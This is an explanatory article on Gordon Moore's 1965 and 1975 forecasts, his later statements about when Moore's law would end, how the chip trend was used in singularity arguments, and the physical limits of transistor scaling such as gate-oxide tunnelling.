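# Gordon Moore on the limits of Moore's law and on the singularity

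## Gordon Moore, Moore's law and the idea of a singularity

Gordon Moore (1929–2023) was an American chemist who co-founded the chipmaker Intel. Moore's law, named after him, is the observation that the number of components on an integrated circuit doubles at a regular interval. An integrated circuit, or chip, is an electronic circuit made as one piece on a slice of semiconductor, usually silicon. Moore's law also figures in arguments about a technological singularity, a point at which machines of more than human intelligence make further change too fast or strange to foresee. Writers who expect a singularity have often cited the steady growth of computing power as a reason to expect it soon. Moore expected his law to end, and in 2008 he described himself as a sceptic about the singularity.

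Moore earned a doctorate in physical chemistry at the California Institute of Technology in 1954, then went to the applied physics laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, where he studied infrared absorption lines and flames. As he recalled in *Gordon E. Moore*, a September 1997 interview in Scientific American, he worked out that the laboratory's published articles cost the government about five dollars a word, wondered whether anyone read them, and began to look for something more practical. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, wanted a chemist for his new company and found Moore's name in the files of a nuclear weapons laboratory that had offered him a job. Moore joined Shockley in 1956 with no background in semiconductors. About a year and a half later, he and seven colleagues left over Shockley's management and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. According to the Computer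 History Museum, he became director of Fairchild's research laboratory in 1959, left to co-found Intel in 1968, and was Intel's chief executive from 1975 to 1987. He wrote the article that made him famous while directing Fairchild's laboratory.

### The article of 1965

Moore published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* in the trade magazine *Electronics* in April 1965. Most chips then went into expensive equipment such as Minuteman missiles. He wanted to persuade engineers that chips would become the cheap way to build electronics.

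Moore's argument is based on the cost per component, where a component is a single transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so each one costs less. But a more complicated chip is also more likely to contain a flaw and be wasted, so beyond a certain number of components, the cost of each one rises again. Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip in 1965. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make as in 1965.

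IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* explains that transistors on a chip do not fail independently. Defects take up space and land at random, and a single one can ruin two neighbouring transistors, so two transistors side by side run about the same risk as one alone. If failures were independent and nine transistors in ten worked, a chip with eight of them would work only 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power).

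Moore then plotted component counts against the year, on a scale where each step up is a doubling. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, reads the points as 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for the years 1962 to 1965, plus a single component for 1959, before anyone had made a chip of this kind. The Computer History Museum's *1965* dates the five points in Moore's internal draft from 1959 to 1964. Five points were little evidence for a forecast. The count had doubled roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 components by 1975.

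Ten doublings multiply a number by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015) says that about 60 components would then fit on a chip in the laboratory, which gives 61,440 after ten doublings. The 64 on Moore's graph gives 65,536. The cheapest count, 50, gives only 51,200, so Moore seems to have projected from the line on his graph rather than the figure in his text. He also checked that 65,000 components would fit on a wafer. Existing methods could place components two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 would need about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were an inch or more across.

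Moore told Scientific American that he had no real sense of how precise his extrapolation was, and that his argument about cheap electronics did not need it to be precise.

### The revision of 1975, and the 18 months

Ten years later, the number of components on a chip had stayed close to Moore's projection. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), a paper for an engineering conference, he split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Sixteen annual doublings make a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines, which let engineers pack components more tightly, accounted for about 32. Together these give 640, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore credited the remainder to "device and circuit cleverness". Designers had learned to use less of the chip's surface for wiring and for the gaps that isolate components, and had shrunk the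 components themselves towards the smallest size that manufacturing tolerances allowed.

Cleverness had contributed more than either of the other two causes, but it was running out. The densest memory chip of the day had hardly any wasted area left, and Moore thought further cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He saw no reason for the trends in chip size and line width to slow in the next few years. By his figures, those two trends had produced a 640-fold gain in sixteen years, or about one doubling every 21 months. Moore put it more loosely, writing that by the end of the decade the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years".

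Many accounts give the doubling period as 18 months and attribute that figure to Moore. Time magazine, introducing an interview with him, wrote that he had revised his forecast to every 18 to 24 months. "I never said 18 months," he told Scientific American. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* traces the figure to David House, an Intel executive, and adds that Moore never formally agreed to it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Moore's law*, House was referring to the performance of chips, not the number of transistors on them. Over ten years, a quantity grows 1,024-fold if it doubles every 12 months, about 100-fold if it doubles every 18 months, and 32-fold if it doubles every two years.

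### Three measures under one name

According to Semiconductor Engineering, Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, was the first to call Moore's observation a law. It is a law only in a loose sense. Moore told Scientific American that it had partly become "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to compete and spent what was needed to do so. People have also applied the name to at least three different measures.

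Moore counted components, but later writers usually count only transistors, the electrically controlled switches from which digital chips are built. Brooks points out that early chips held many more components than transistors.

The second measure is processor speed. Smaller transistors switch faster, so for a long time chips with more transistors were also faster, and it was easy to confuse transistor count with speed. The same confusion appeared in the scientific press. Physics Today's *Has Moore’s Law generated Moore’s Era?* (2015), a survey of coverage at the law's fiftieth anniversary, introduces the law as a prediction about "the evolution of computing power", which is not what Moore had plotted.

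Another measure is computing per dollar, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum will buy. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, charts it for 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. The series begins more than half a century before the first chip, so chips alone cannot explain all of it.

These measures can diverge. A manufacturer may double the transistors on a chip without making it run any faster, and a computer may become cheaper because its designers use the same transistors better. The claim that Moore's law is over, or that it will continue, is therefore vague unless the speaker specifies the measure. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, complains that interpretations of the law have spread far beyond Moore's original assumptions about the cost of making chips. Mollick (2006) goes further and argues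 that the revisions made the law look accurate, since it is really a series of different laws that replaced one another as the industry changed.

### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

The central argument for a singularity was developed independently of Moore's work, though it appeared in the same year as his article. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent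 machine before the end of the twentieth century.

Good's reasoning requires that one machine exceed a certain level of ability, however it gets there, and that each improvement in design make the next one possible. It does not assume any rate of progress in hardware.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, popularized the name "singularity" and gave a date for it. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, speaking of "some essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) made superhuman intelligence the essence of the idea and described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

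Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: in computers, in large networks, through close links between people and machines, or through biology. The first three depended largely on better hardware. Hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, and Vinge expected such intelligence within thirty years, "based largely on this trend". He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

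Vinge also described how he might be wrong. A minority of researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed. If so, the computers of 1992 could fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that hardware performance might then level off in the early 2000s, because people would fail to automate increasingly complex chip design. In that case there would be some very powerful machines but no singularity.

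### How Moravec and Kurzweil used the trend

For his hardware curve, Vinge cited *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. To compare the brain with computers, Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because it was the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. The retina detects edges and motion, as did roboticists' vision programs, and by comparing the two he estimated that a computer would need a billion operations a second to match a retina. He then scaled this up by the number of neurons to get ten trillion operations a second for the whole brain. By extending the historical fall in the cost of computing, he projected that a computer this powerful would be available for $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

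The calculation can be roughly reproduced. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec put the historical rate of improvement at a thousandfold every twenty years, which is a doubling about every two years. Computers in robotics laboratories in the mid-1980s managed about a million operations a second. Reaching ten trillion requires a ten-millionfold increase, or about 23 doublings. At two years each, these would take 46 years, until just after 2030.

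Moravec kept changing his estimate of the brain's computing power. He began in the 1970s with one trillion operations a second, from a count of switching operations in the brain. In the 1990s he moved to 100 trillion, after scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. With exponential growth, such errors make little difference to the timing. A tenfold underestimate adds a little over three doublings, less than seven years at Moravec's rate. It matters much more if the trend stops short of the target, because computers would then not reach it on that trend, however long it took.

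Moravec's own adviser, the AI researcher John McCarthy, raised a different objection. He held that computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec accepted that software was a separate problem, and hoped that robotics would solve it by adding abilities to machines a few at a time, much as evolution had done with animals. His curve was a forecast only of when the hardware would be good enough, so it could not show that anyone would know how to use it.

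The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil gave the trend a much larger role. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy in 49 twentieth-century calculating machines, and found that the doubling time had fallen from three years before 1950 to one year by the time he wrote. Accelerating returns is his claim that information technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next, and that when one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it and the growth continues. Kurzweil counted the chip as the fifth such technology, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected Moore's law in the narrow sense to end by 2019. His singularity was also broader than Good's explosion. He meant change so fast that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

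Critics still treated the chip trend as the foundation of Kurzweil's forecast. Big Think's *What's the Big Idea?* reports their complaint that his date for the singularity, 2045, depends on the shaky assumption that Moore's law will continue to hold. Moore was an obvious person to ask, because he had measured the trend, corrected his description of it, and led a company that spent heavily to keep it going.

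## What Moore said about the end of Moore's law

In May 2005, a month after the fortieth anniversary of his article, Moore told a meeting in Philadelphia that he had been asked at least a hundred times that year when the law would end. His main recorded answers date from 2003 to 2015. He never claimed that the law could last forever, but his estimates of how long it would last varied, and he did not always have the same limit in mind.

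Moore was interested in the law's limits long before reporters asked about them. The Science History Institute's *Moore's Law at 40* (2005), a set of recordings from the Philadelphia meeting, includes a talk by Carver Mead, the professor who named the law. Mead recalled that in the 1960s Moore asked him whether electron tunnelling, the leakage of electrons through a barrier too thin to stop them, would limit how small a transistor could be. Mead had worked on tunnelling but had never considered this. The question led to a 1971 paper that described a workable transistor with a channel 0.15 micrometres long, far smaller than anything then in production. This account relies mostly on Mead's memory, because when he brought up the conversation that September, Moore remembered it only "rather vaguely".

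### The speech of 2003

Moore gave his fullest account in a speech on 10 February 2003, at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in San Francisco. Two different transcripts exist. Only Intel's version, Moore's *Keynote Transcript* (2003), includes the audience's questions. The other, Moore's *No Exponential is Forever*, is on a website about the history of engineering.

Moore opened by saying that no physical quantity can keep changing exponentially forever, and that anyone who projects one far enough will arrive at "some kind of catastrophe". This applies to more than chips. A quantity that doubles at a regular interval eventually passes any fixed bound, and physical things have bounds, such as the size of a factory, the number of customers in a market, or the number of atoms in a layer of material. But we can't tell from this claim when the growth will end. It was just as true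 in 1965, and the number of components on a chip had since doubled more than twenty times.

Later in the speech Moore made a narrower claim, about the size of transistors, and this time he gave a date. Each new generation of chip manufacturing had cut the width of the lines on a chip to about 0.7 of the previous width. Since 0.7 squared is about a half, each generation doubled the number of transistors that fit in a given area. Moore said chipmakers could continue this way from the processes then in volume production down to transistors of about 30 nanometres. The industry's official forecast allowed three years for each generation, but companies had lately managed one every two years. He concluded that conventional scaling had ten years left, plus or minus two.

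Moore did not explain how he arrived at 8 to 12 years, but the range matches four generations of two to three years each. Shrinking features to 0.7 times their size four times would take them from about 125 nanometres to 30, and 125 is close to the 130-nanometre process then in use. By this estimate, conventional scaling would end between 2011 and 2015.

Moore then said it was unclear whether conventional devices would work below a certain size, which is 30 nanometres in Intel's transcript and 20 in the other. Intel's figure is more likely, because in both transcripts Moore had just given 30 nanometres as the reach of conventional transistors. But Intel's transcript also has him describing 16-nanometre lines as a quarter of the wavelength of 193-nanometre light. A quarter of 193 is about 48, so the other transcript's figure of 50 nanometres must be right.

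In either version, Moore was estimating how long one kind of transistor could keep shrinking. He thought a transistor of a different shape, with the control electrode wrapped around three sides of the silicon, was a realistic way to continue. So he did not mean that Moore's law would stop when conventional scaling did.

After the speech, one person asked Moore what would happen to productivity if the law hit a wall. He replied that none of the obstacles was "an abrupt wall" and that progress would "degrade rather gracefully" instead of halting. He reminded another questioner that he had already changed the slope of his curve in 1975, "and nobody cared". As for how long the law would last, he thought that "another decade is probably straightforward", though complicated and expensive. By the end of that decade, designers would have billions of transistors on each chip, and he expected them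 to find new uses for these even if the number stopped growing.

### Extrapolating to absurdity

Moore liked to illustrate his general claim by extending a trend until the result was ridiculous. In 1975 he plotted the diameter of wafers, the silicon slices on which chips are made, and extended the line to the year 2000. In Fortt's *Live* (2007), a reporter's running notes on a public interview, Moore recalls that wafers were then three inches across and that his line reached 57 inches, or nearly a metre and a half. The diameter would have had to double about every six years to reach that size, but it doubled only twice in thirty years, to the 12-inch wafers in use in 2005.

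Moore said at the Philadelphia meeting that he had drawn some of these projections "just to prove how ridiculous it was to extrapolate exponentials", according to the Science History Institute's machine-made transcript. Pat Gelsinger, an Intel executive, said that morning, also in the institute's recordings, that the wafer plot came from an April Fool's issue of Intel's internal magazine. The two accounts can both be true, and both treat the plot as a joke. Moore added that the 12-inch wafer had surprised him about as much as a 57-inch one would have.

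Moore used the chip industry's revenue as another example. In 2003 he told his audience that when he last plotted this revenue against the output of the world economy, the lines crossed in 2017. "So at that time we took over the entire economy," he said. Since that could not happen, the industry's growth had to slow.

The other figures in the speech do not lead to 2017. Moore put revenue growth at about 14% a year over 35 years, and at that rate revenue would grow about sixfold between 2003 and 2017. He also put the industry at roughly 1% of the American economy. Even if the rest of the economy stopped growing, an industry with a 1% share would need 35 years at 14% to reach 100%. Moore may have drawn his line through a few boom years, or plotted a broader industry than chips, since the transcript has a gap just before the word "revenue". The exact year matters little to his point, because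 an industry that always grows faster than the economy must eventually overtake it.

The one way to avoid this conclusion is for chips to speed up the growth of the whole economy, so that the lines stay apart. Moore mentioned this possibility but said he was not enough of an optimist to believe it.

People can tell from an absurd result that something in a calculation is wrong without knowing what. A story Moore told in Philadelphia illustrates this, although he did not draw the moral himself. At a conference in New York in 1965, the heads of the leading chip companies made predictions for the next ten years. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to use 750 million gates (small circuits that each perform one logical operation) a year. Another speaker predicted 250,000 gates per wafer, and a third predicted that a finished wafer would cost $10. Together these predictions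 meant that 3,000 wafers a year would meet world demand, at a total manufacturing cost of $30,000.

At the time, Moore and his colleagues thought that Haggerty was perceptive and that 250,000 gates on a wafer was ridiculous. The industry then reached 250,000 gates, and the $10 was roughly right for a given area of silicon after inflation. Haggerty's forecast had looked more cautious, but it was badly wrong because he greatly underestimated how many gates people would want. A forecast of the law's end could fail in the same way, because someone who knows only that a trend leads somewhere strange cannot tell whether it will slow next year or in thirty years.

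In Courtland's *The Law That's Not a Law* (2015), an interview for IEEE Spectrum, Moore also recalled telling audiences that if cars had improved as fast as chips, they would go a million miles on a gallon of fuel and reach several hundred thousand miles an hour. A listener once pointed out that such a car would be two inches long. Unlike a car, a transistor gets better in nearly every respect as it shrinks. It performs better, uses less power and, because more of them fit on each chip, makes the whole system more reliable. This is why Moore's law had lasted so long, and why the size of atoms mattered to Moore more than any other limit.

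### What he said in the anniversary year

Moore spoke about the law's future at least five times in 2005, and his answers sound more different than they are.

On 9 March he met reporters in San Francisco. "Any material made of atoms has a fundamental limit," he said, as quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Moore says nanoelectronics face tough challenges* (2005). He suggested making the chips bigger. He gave no date for the limit, but he said progress might slow until the number of transistors doubled only every three or four years. That would end Moore's law in its 1975 form, in which the number doubles every two years. Instead of growing 32-fold in ten years, the number would grow about tenfold if it doubled every three years, and less than sixfold if it doubled every four. Chips would still be improving quickly by the standards of most industries.

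Several outlets carried the wording of this March report. The Kurzweil Library credits the New York Times, whereas *Moore says nanoelectronics face tough challenges* (2005), a Linux.com notice with the same title and date, links to News.com, CNET's technology news site. Moore's remark about atoms is in quotation marks, so it is probably close to what he said, but the slower rate of doubling is a reporter's summary.

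In an April interview for the anniversary, Moore said that the law "can't continue forever" and that transistors were approaching the size of atoms. He thought there were "another 10 to 20 years before we reach a fundamental limit", which would be between 2015 and 2025. Even then, he said, manufacturers could make larger chips, with billions of transistors.

The article's headline was "Moore's Law is dead", and the reporter attributed this claim to Moore in the first sentence, but wrote in the next that the trend would "eventually end". Only the second statement matches the quotations, because Moore gave the trend another 10 to 20 years.

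A headline from two years earlier exaggerated in the other direction. *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003), CNET's report on the San Francisco speech, said that the law would continue for at least another ten years. Moore had said, less definitely, that another decade was "probably straightforward". Kanellos also quoted him as saying that there is "certainly no end to creativity". In Intel's transcript, Moore says that creativity in the industry would not end if shrinking stopped, so Kanellos turned a remark about what would happen after the law ended into general encouragement.

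Moore's estimates of how long the law would last moved later between 2003 and 2005, although anyone who read only the two headlines would conclude that he had lost faith in it. In 2003 he was comfortable with another ten years, until about 2013. In April 2005 he gave 2015 as the earliest date for the fundamental limit.

Moore gave no date for the end of Moore's law in another interview, first published on the CBS News website on 18 April 2005 and republished in *Moore's law turns 50* (Magid, 2015). He told Magid that an "impenetrable wall" had always seemed to lie a few generations ahead, and that engineers had found a way around it every time.

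In Philadelphia on 13 May, Moore sounded more optimistic still. Asked when the law would end, he replied "not very soon". He said he had always been able to see two or three generations ahead, and after talking to Intel's researchers he could now see four. He saw no end to the law, but said he could see only "a decade or so ahead".

Seeing four generations ahead was less of an advance than Moore made it sound, because the generations had become shorter. He explained in the same talk that once companies realised a new generation came every three years, each tried to get ahead of its competitors, and the interval fell to two. Moore could therefore see about as far ahead in years as he always had, since three generations of three years cover nine years and four generations of two years cover eight.

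Moore did this conversion himself on 29 September, in a public conversation with Mead at the Computer History Museum in California, which Microprocessor Report (2005) recorded and transcribed. He said he could see three or four generations of about two years each, and therefore "six to eight years further into the future", perhaps more. He called the existence of atoms a fundamental limitation that was "not that far away", and noted that the insulating layer in the most advanced transistors was already about three molecules thick. He said chipmakers would have to stop making things smaller "one of these days".

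In these last two talks Moore was describing how far ahead he could see a way forward, which is different from predicting when the law will end. His September 2005 estimate of six to eight years does not contradict his April estimate of 10 to 20 years, because in September he was saying how far ahead engineers had plans and in April how long it would take to reach a physical barrier.

### Money as a limit

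Moore thought that costs as well as atoms might slow the law down, though what he said about costs changed over the years.

In 2003 he connected the law to the size of the market. The industry's revenue is the number of transistors it sells multiplied by their average price. By Moore's figures, shipments had grown by about 80% a year for 35 years and revenue by about 14%, so the average price must have fallen by about 37% a year. This fall in price allowed customers to buy many more transistors without spending much more. If prices stopped falling, spending would have to rise as quickly as shipments. An industry that made up 1% of the economy and grew by 80% a year would take up all of it in less than eight years, so shipments would slow down long before that. Moore said that either the curve for transistors or the curve for revenue would have to bend.

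The machines were also getting more expensive. Moore remembered thinking that the industry could never afford a machine costing a million dollars. By 2003, one tool for lithography, the process that prints patterns on silicon, cost more than ten million. He joked that the next kind of tool would at least keep the industry "on the exponential" for the price of lithography equipment. In Philadelphia he called the exponential rise in equipment prices an interesting economic challenge, since the industry was no longer growing especially fast.

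More expensive machines did not necessarily make transistors more expensive, because the machines also produced more. In Microprocessor Report's September 2005 transcript, Moore put the cost of a new chip factory at $3 billion, up from $2 billion. But he thought the cost per unit area of silicon had gone down, because the newer factories used larger wafers.

Ten years later, Rachel Courtland, interviewing him for IEEE Spectrum, pointed out that his 1965 prediction had been about the cost of components and asked whether an economic law would have an economic end. Moore expected "a technological demise rather than an economic one", because people would keep cutting the cost of their products for quite a while after they could no longer make them smaller. But he agreed that cost and physics were connected. Intel had started with $3 million in total, he said, which would no longer pay for one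 tool. Many companies had already decided that they could not afford the next generation.

Moore thought that cost would reduce the number of companies competing to make smaller transistors, and that physical limits would stop the shrinking. If the cost per transistor could keep falling after that, the economic trend he originally cared about could outlast Moore's law.

### The estimates of 2007 and 2015

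On 18 September 2007, the radio presenter Moira Gunn interviewed Moore at the Intel Developer Forum in San Francisco. Ferguson (2007), in *Gordon Moore Reflects on Chips, Cubicles and Fishing*, quotes him as saying that "there is an end" to Moore's law, as there is to any physical quantity that grows exponentially. Moore cited the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had named two limits, the speed of light and the fact that matter is made of atoms. Fortt also reported this, along with Moore's comment that the industry was getting close to both limits.

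The reporters paraphrased Moore's estimate of the time remaining rather than quoting it. Ferguson wrote that the law would reach its natural conclusion "perhaps within 10 to 15 years". Fortt, taking notes in the same room, wrote that Moore expected "some kind of real limit" in another decade or decade and a half. Since they wrote down the same range independently, Moore very probably gave it. It is less certain what he expected to happen then. A law reaching its conclusion sounds final, whereas a real limit on the size of transistors would leave room for larger chips, which Moore had suggested in 2005. Ferguson's summaries also need some care, because he describes Moore's law as a doubling of processing power every 18 months, and Moore had publicly disowned that version.

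Courtland's interview with Moore, published in April 2015 for the law's fiftieth anniversary, contains his last estimate in this record. When she remarked that he had predicted the end of the law several times, he objected: "I have never quite predicted the end of it." He explained that he had only said he could never see more than the next couple of generations, and that there seemed to be some kind of wall after that, but the walls kept receding.

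Moore's objection is partly fair. In 2003 and in his later talks of 2005, he described how far ahead he could see and warned that he could not see past that point. In April 2005 and in 2007, though, he gave a range of years for a fundamental limit, which most people would call a prediction. His objection, with its "quite", holds for those statements only if the end of shrinking is distinguished from the end of the law.

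He then went further than before, telling Courtland that Hawking was right about the two limits and that chipmakers would be "right up against them" within a couple of generations. He did not see how anyone could get around either one. He expected the law to die "in the next decade or so", around 2025, which did not surprise him because every technology eventually levels off. He thought designers would still have plenty of room for invention with billions of transistors on a chip.

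The table below lists Moore's dated statements. Where he said only how far ahead he could see, the last column gives the earliest end date consistent with his words.

| Date | Occasion | Limit he had in mind | Time he allowed | Years implied | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | Solid-State Circuits Conference, speech | Shrinking of conventional transistors | 10 years, plus or minus 2 | 2011 to 2015 | Two transcripts |
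| February 2003 | Same conference, questions | None in particular; no abrupt wall | Another decade, "probably straightforward" | After about 2013 | Transcript |
| March 2005 | Meeting with reporters | Atoms | None given; doubling might slow to every 3 or 4 years | None | News report with quotations |
| April 2005 | Anniversary interview | Atoms | 10 to 20 years | 2015 to 2025 | Quotations in a news article |
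| May 2005 | "Moore's Law at 40", Philadelphia | No end in sight | Four generations, or a decade or so | After about 2013 to 2015 | Machine transcript |
| September 2005 | Computer History Museum | Atoms | Six to eight years visible | After about 2011 to 2013 | Magazine's transcript |
| September 2007 | Intel Developer Forum | Atoms and the speed of light | 10 to 15 years | 2017 to 2022 | Paraphrase by two reporters |
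| April 2015 | IEEE Spectrum interview | Atoms and the speed of light | "The next decade or so" | About 2025 | Edited transcript |

Moore's statements of 2003 and 2015 fit the idea that he was simply saying he could see about ten years ahead. Both times he gave the law about a decade, so the implied end date moved by the full twelve years between them, from 2013 to 2025. His two estimates of a fundamental limit fit better with a calculation of when transistors would reach a fixed physical size, which should give roughly the same year whenever he made it. The middle of his range was 2020 in April 2005 and between 2019 and 2020 in 2007, so the date hardly moved over those two years.

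Moore knew such forecasts were unreliable. At the Computer History Museum, Mead reminded Moore that he used to say engineers are too optimistic about the short run, but that in the long run technology goes much further than they can foresee. Moore agreed that he had said something like that, but said he did not think it was original.

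## The physical limits Moore had in mind

Moore's usual reason for expecting an end to his law was that materials consist of atoms. "We can't go smaller than that," the Sun Journal quoted him as saying. But a transistor's thinnest layer is at least 20 times thinner than the transistor is long, so that layer can be down to a few atoms while the rest still has plenty of room to shrink.

### How a transistor switches, and why it leaks

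The transistor in a digital chip has two terminals in the silicon, the source and the drain, with a short gap between them called the channel. Above the channel is an electrode called the gate, and a thin layer, the gate insulator, separates the gate from the silicon. For decades the insulator was silicon dioxide, which engineers call the oxide. With no voltage on the gate, the channel acts as a barrier to electrons. A positive voltage on the gate attracts electrons to the surface of the silicon, and above a certain voltage, the threshold, current flows from source to drain. (Chips also contain a second type of transistor that works with the opposite polarity.)

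In a shorter channel, the drain is closer to the source, and the drain's voltage begins to affect the barrier too. The gate then can't switch the transistor off properly. Engineers maintained the gate's control by thinning the oxide that insulates it from the silicon. Taur (2002), in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, put the necessary thickness at a twentieth to a twenty-fifth of the channel's length. A channel of 30 nanometres (nm) therefore needs an oxide 1.2 to 1.5 nm thick.

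An oxide this thin no longer blocks electrons completely. In quantum mechanics, an electron behaves as a wave, which dies away exponentially inside an insulator. If the insulator is thin enough, some of the wave reaches the far side, and the electron has a corresponding chance of appearing there, an effect called tunnelling. The chance is roughly proportional to e<sup>−t/d</sup>, where t is the insulator's thickness and d is a length that depends on the material. On textbook values, d is about 0.09 nm for silicon dioxide, so the leakage current rises about tenfold for every 0.2 nm reduction in thickness. Thinning an oxide from 1.2 to 0.84 nm, an ordinary scaling step of 0.7, would raise the leakage about 60-fold.

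Taur found that lowering the voltage hardly reduces tunnelling through such thin layers. He assumed that the gates on a chip cover about a tenth of a square centimetre in total and that the chip can tolerate a leakage of about 10 amps per square centimetre, or one amp overall. This puts the thinnest usable oxide at 1.0 to 1.5 nm. Timp (2000), at Bell Labs, had put it at 1.3 nm. Thompson, Packan and Bohr at Intel had also forecast, in *MOS Scaling*, that tunnelling would set a fundamental limit for silicon dioxide.

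Chipmakers had already reached that point by 2003. Moore's slides for a speech that February list an oxide thickness of 1.2 nm for the 90 nm process. He was more surprised by how thin this layer had become than by how narrow the printed lines were. Around the time of Intel's founding, he had calculated that layers thinner than about 100 nm would be too uneven to work, because he assumed the atoms would land at random. But the oxide grows by a chemical reaction with the silicon, which produces a very even layer. Moore, a chemist, told his audience that he should have realised this.

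### Two or three generations, or 10 to 20 years

In the April 2005 interview, Moore said that transistors were two or three generations from the size of atoms and that they would reach a fundamental limit in 10 to 20 years. But at about two years each, two or three generations would take only four to six years, and the printed features of a chip would still be far larger than an atom.

Chipmakers name each generation after a length, which at that time was roughly the size of its smallest features. In a lecture from the same month, *CMOS Scaling Limits and Nanoelectronic Devices*, Nishi (2005) lists the 65 nm generation for 2005, followed by 45, 32 and 22 nm at two-year intervals, each about 0.7 times the length before it. Nishi also shows a microscope image of a 30 nm channel that was 78 columns of silicon atoms long, so the columns were 0.385 nm apart. Silicon's crystal pattern repeats every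 0.54 nm, which is √2 times that distance. A single silicon atom is about 0.21 nm wide (Fortune, 2024).

The table applies the factor of 0.7 to a 65 nm feature and to a 1.2 nm insulator.

| Generations after 2005 | Year, at two years each | Feature size (nm) | Insulator thickness (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2005 | 65 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2007 | 46 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2009 | 32 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 2011 | 22 | 0.41 |
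| 5 | 2015 | 11 | Less than one atom |
| 10 | 2025 | 1.8 | Less than one atom |
| 13 | 2031 | 0.63 | Less than one atom |
| 14 | 2033 | 0.44 | Less than one atom |

Shrinking from 65 nm to the crystal spacing of 0.54 nm, by a factor of 0.7 per step, takes ln(65/0.54) / ln(1/0.7), or about 13.4 steps. At two years each, that is about 27 years. Channels were shorter than the generation names suggest. Semiconductor Digest's *Material challenges for silicon nanoelectronics* (2005) says that a transistor with a 10 nm channel could support the 22 nm generation. But starting from half the length removes only two steps.

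The insulator, however, would reach the crystal spacing in two or three generations, the number Moore gave, so he may have been thinking of the insulator when he said that atoms were so close. The published quotation refers to the size of the transistor, but the words "of transistor" are in square brackets, which means the reporter added them.

*Gordon Moore joins IDF's 10th year celebration* (Smalley, 2007) quotes Moore describing the insulator in similar terms. He said that the oxide had got down to five molecular layers before Intel replaced it, and that "you clearly can't go below one", then added that "you really can't go below five". Five is plausible, because in Nishi's image 13 layers of silicon atoms had gone into 3.5 nm of oxide, so 1.2 nm would take between four and five. If five layers was the practical minimum, though, the oxide had already reached its limit by April 2005, and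 "two or three generations" could only be the time left before it was a single layer thick.

A simpler explanation for the number is that it was how far ahead Moore could see, rather than how far away atomic limits were. In an interview with Engineer Live (2005), also for the anniversary, he said he could see the next two or three generations going ahead, so there were 10 to 20 years left. In the April interview, he also said that two or three generations was as far as anyone had ever been able to see. Three years later, in Physics Today's *Moore looks beyond the law* (2008), he gave the same number, expecting fundamental problems within "the next two or three generations of shrinking".

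Moore's 10 to 20 years is a reasonable estimate for the transistor as a whole. That is five to ten generations, which would shrink features from 65 nm to between 11 and 1.8 nm. In The Kurzweil Library's *Barrett* (2005), Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, predicted that traditional chipmaking would reach 5 nm. In *Nanotechnology Overview*, Wong (2005) thought it would be difficult to make any device much smaller than 2 to 3 nm, because electrons tunnel through anything that small. Both figures fall within the range implied by Moore's estimate.

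So Moore probably meant that he could see two or three generations ahead and that shrinking would stop some time after that. His words support this reading better than the insulator reading, but the insulator was the only part of the transistor that was two or three generations from the size of an atom.

Atoms cause another problem well before a part is one atom thick. Chipmakers add small amounts of other elements to the silicon, partly to set the threshold voltage. If a channel contains N impurity atoms on average, the actual number varies at random by about √N. That is 1% for 10,000 atoms but 10% for 100, at which point neighbouring transistors start to switch at noticeably different voltages. Moore told Physics Today in 2008 that he was amazed this had not yet caused trouble. But variation was already considerable by then. In Intel data from Wong's lecture, chips from a 130 nm process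 differed by about 30% in speed and five- to tenfold in leakage, though impurity atoms are only one of the causes.

### Voltage, heat and the end of faster clocks

Current also leaks from source to drain when the transistor is off, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to get over the barrier in the channel. Lowering the threshold voltage lowers the barrier, and Taur calculated that this leakage grows about tenfold for every 0.1 volt reduction. On a chip with 100 million transistors, he allowed each one a few hundredths of a microamp, which adds up to a few amps. This limit keeps the threshold at 0.2 volts or more. A transistor also becomes much slower unless its supply voltage is several times the threshold, so the supply has to stay at about one volt.

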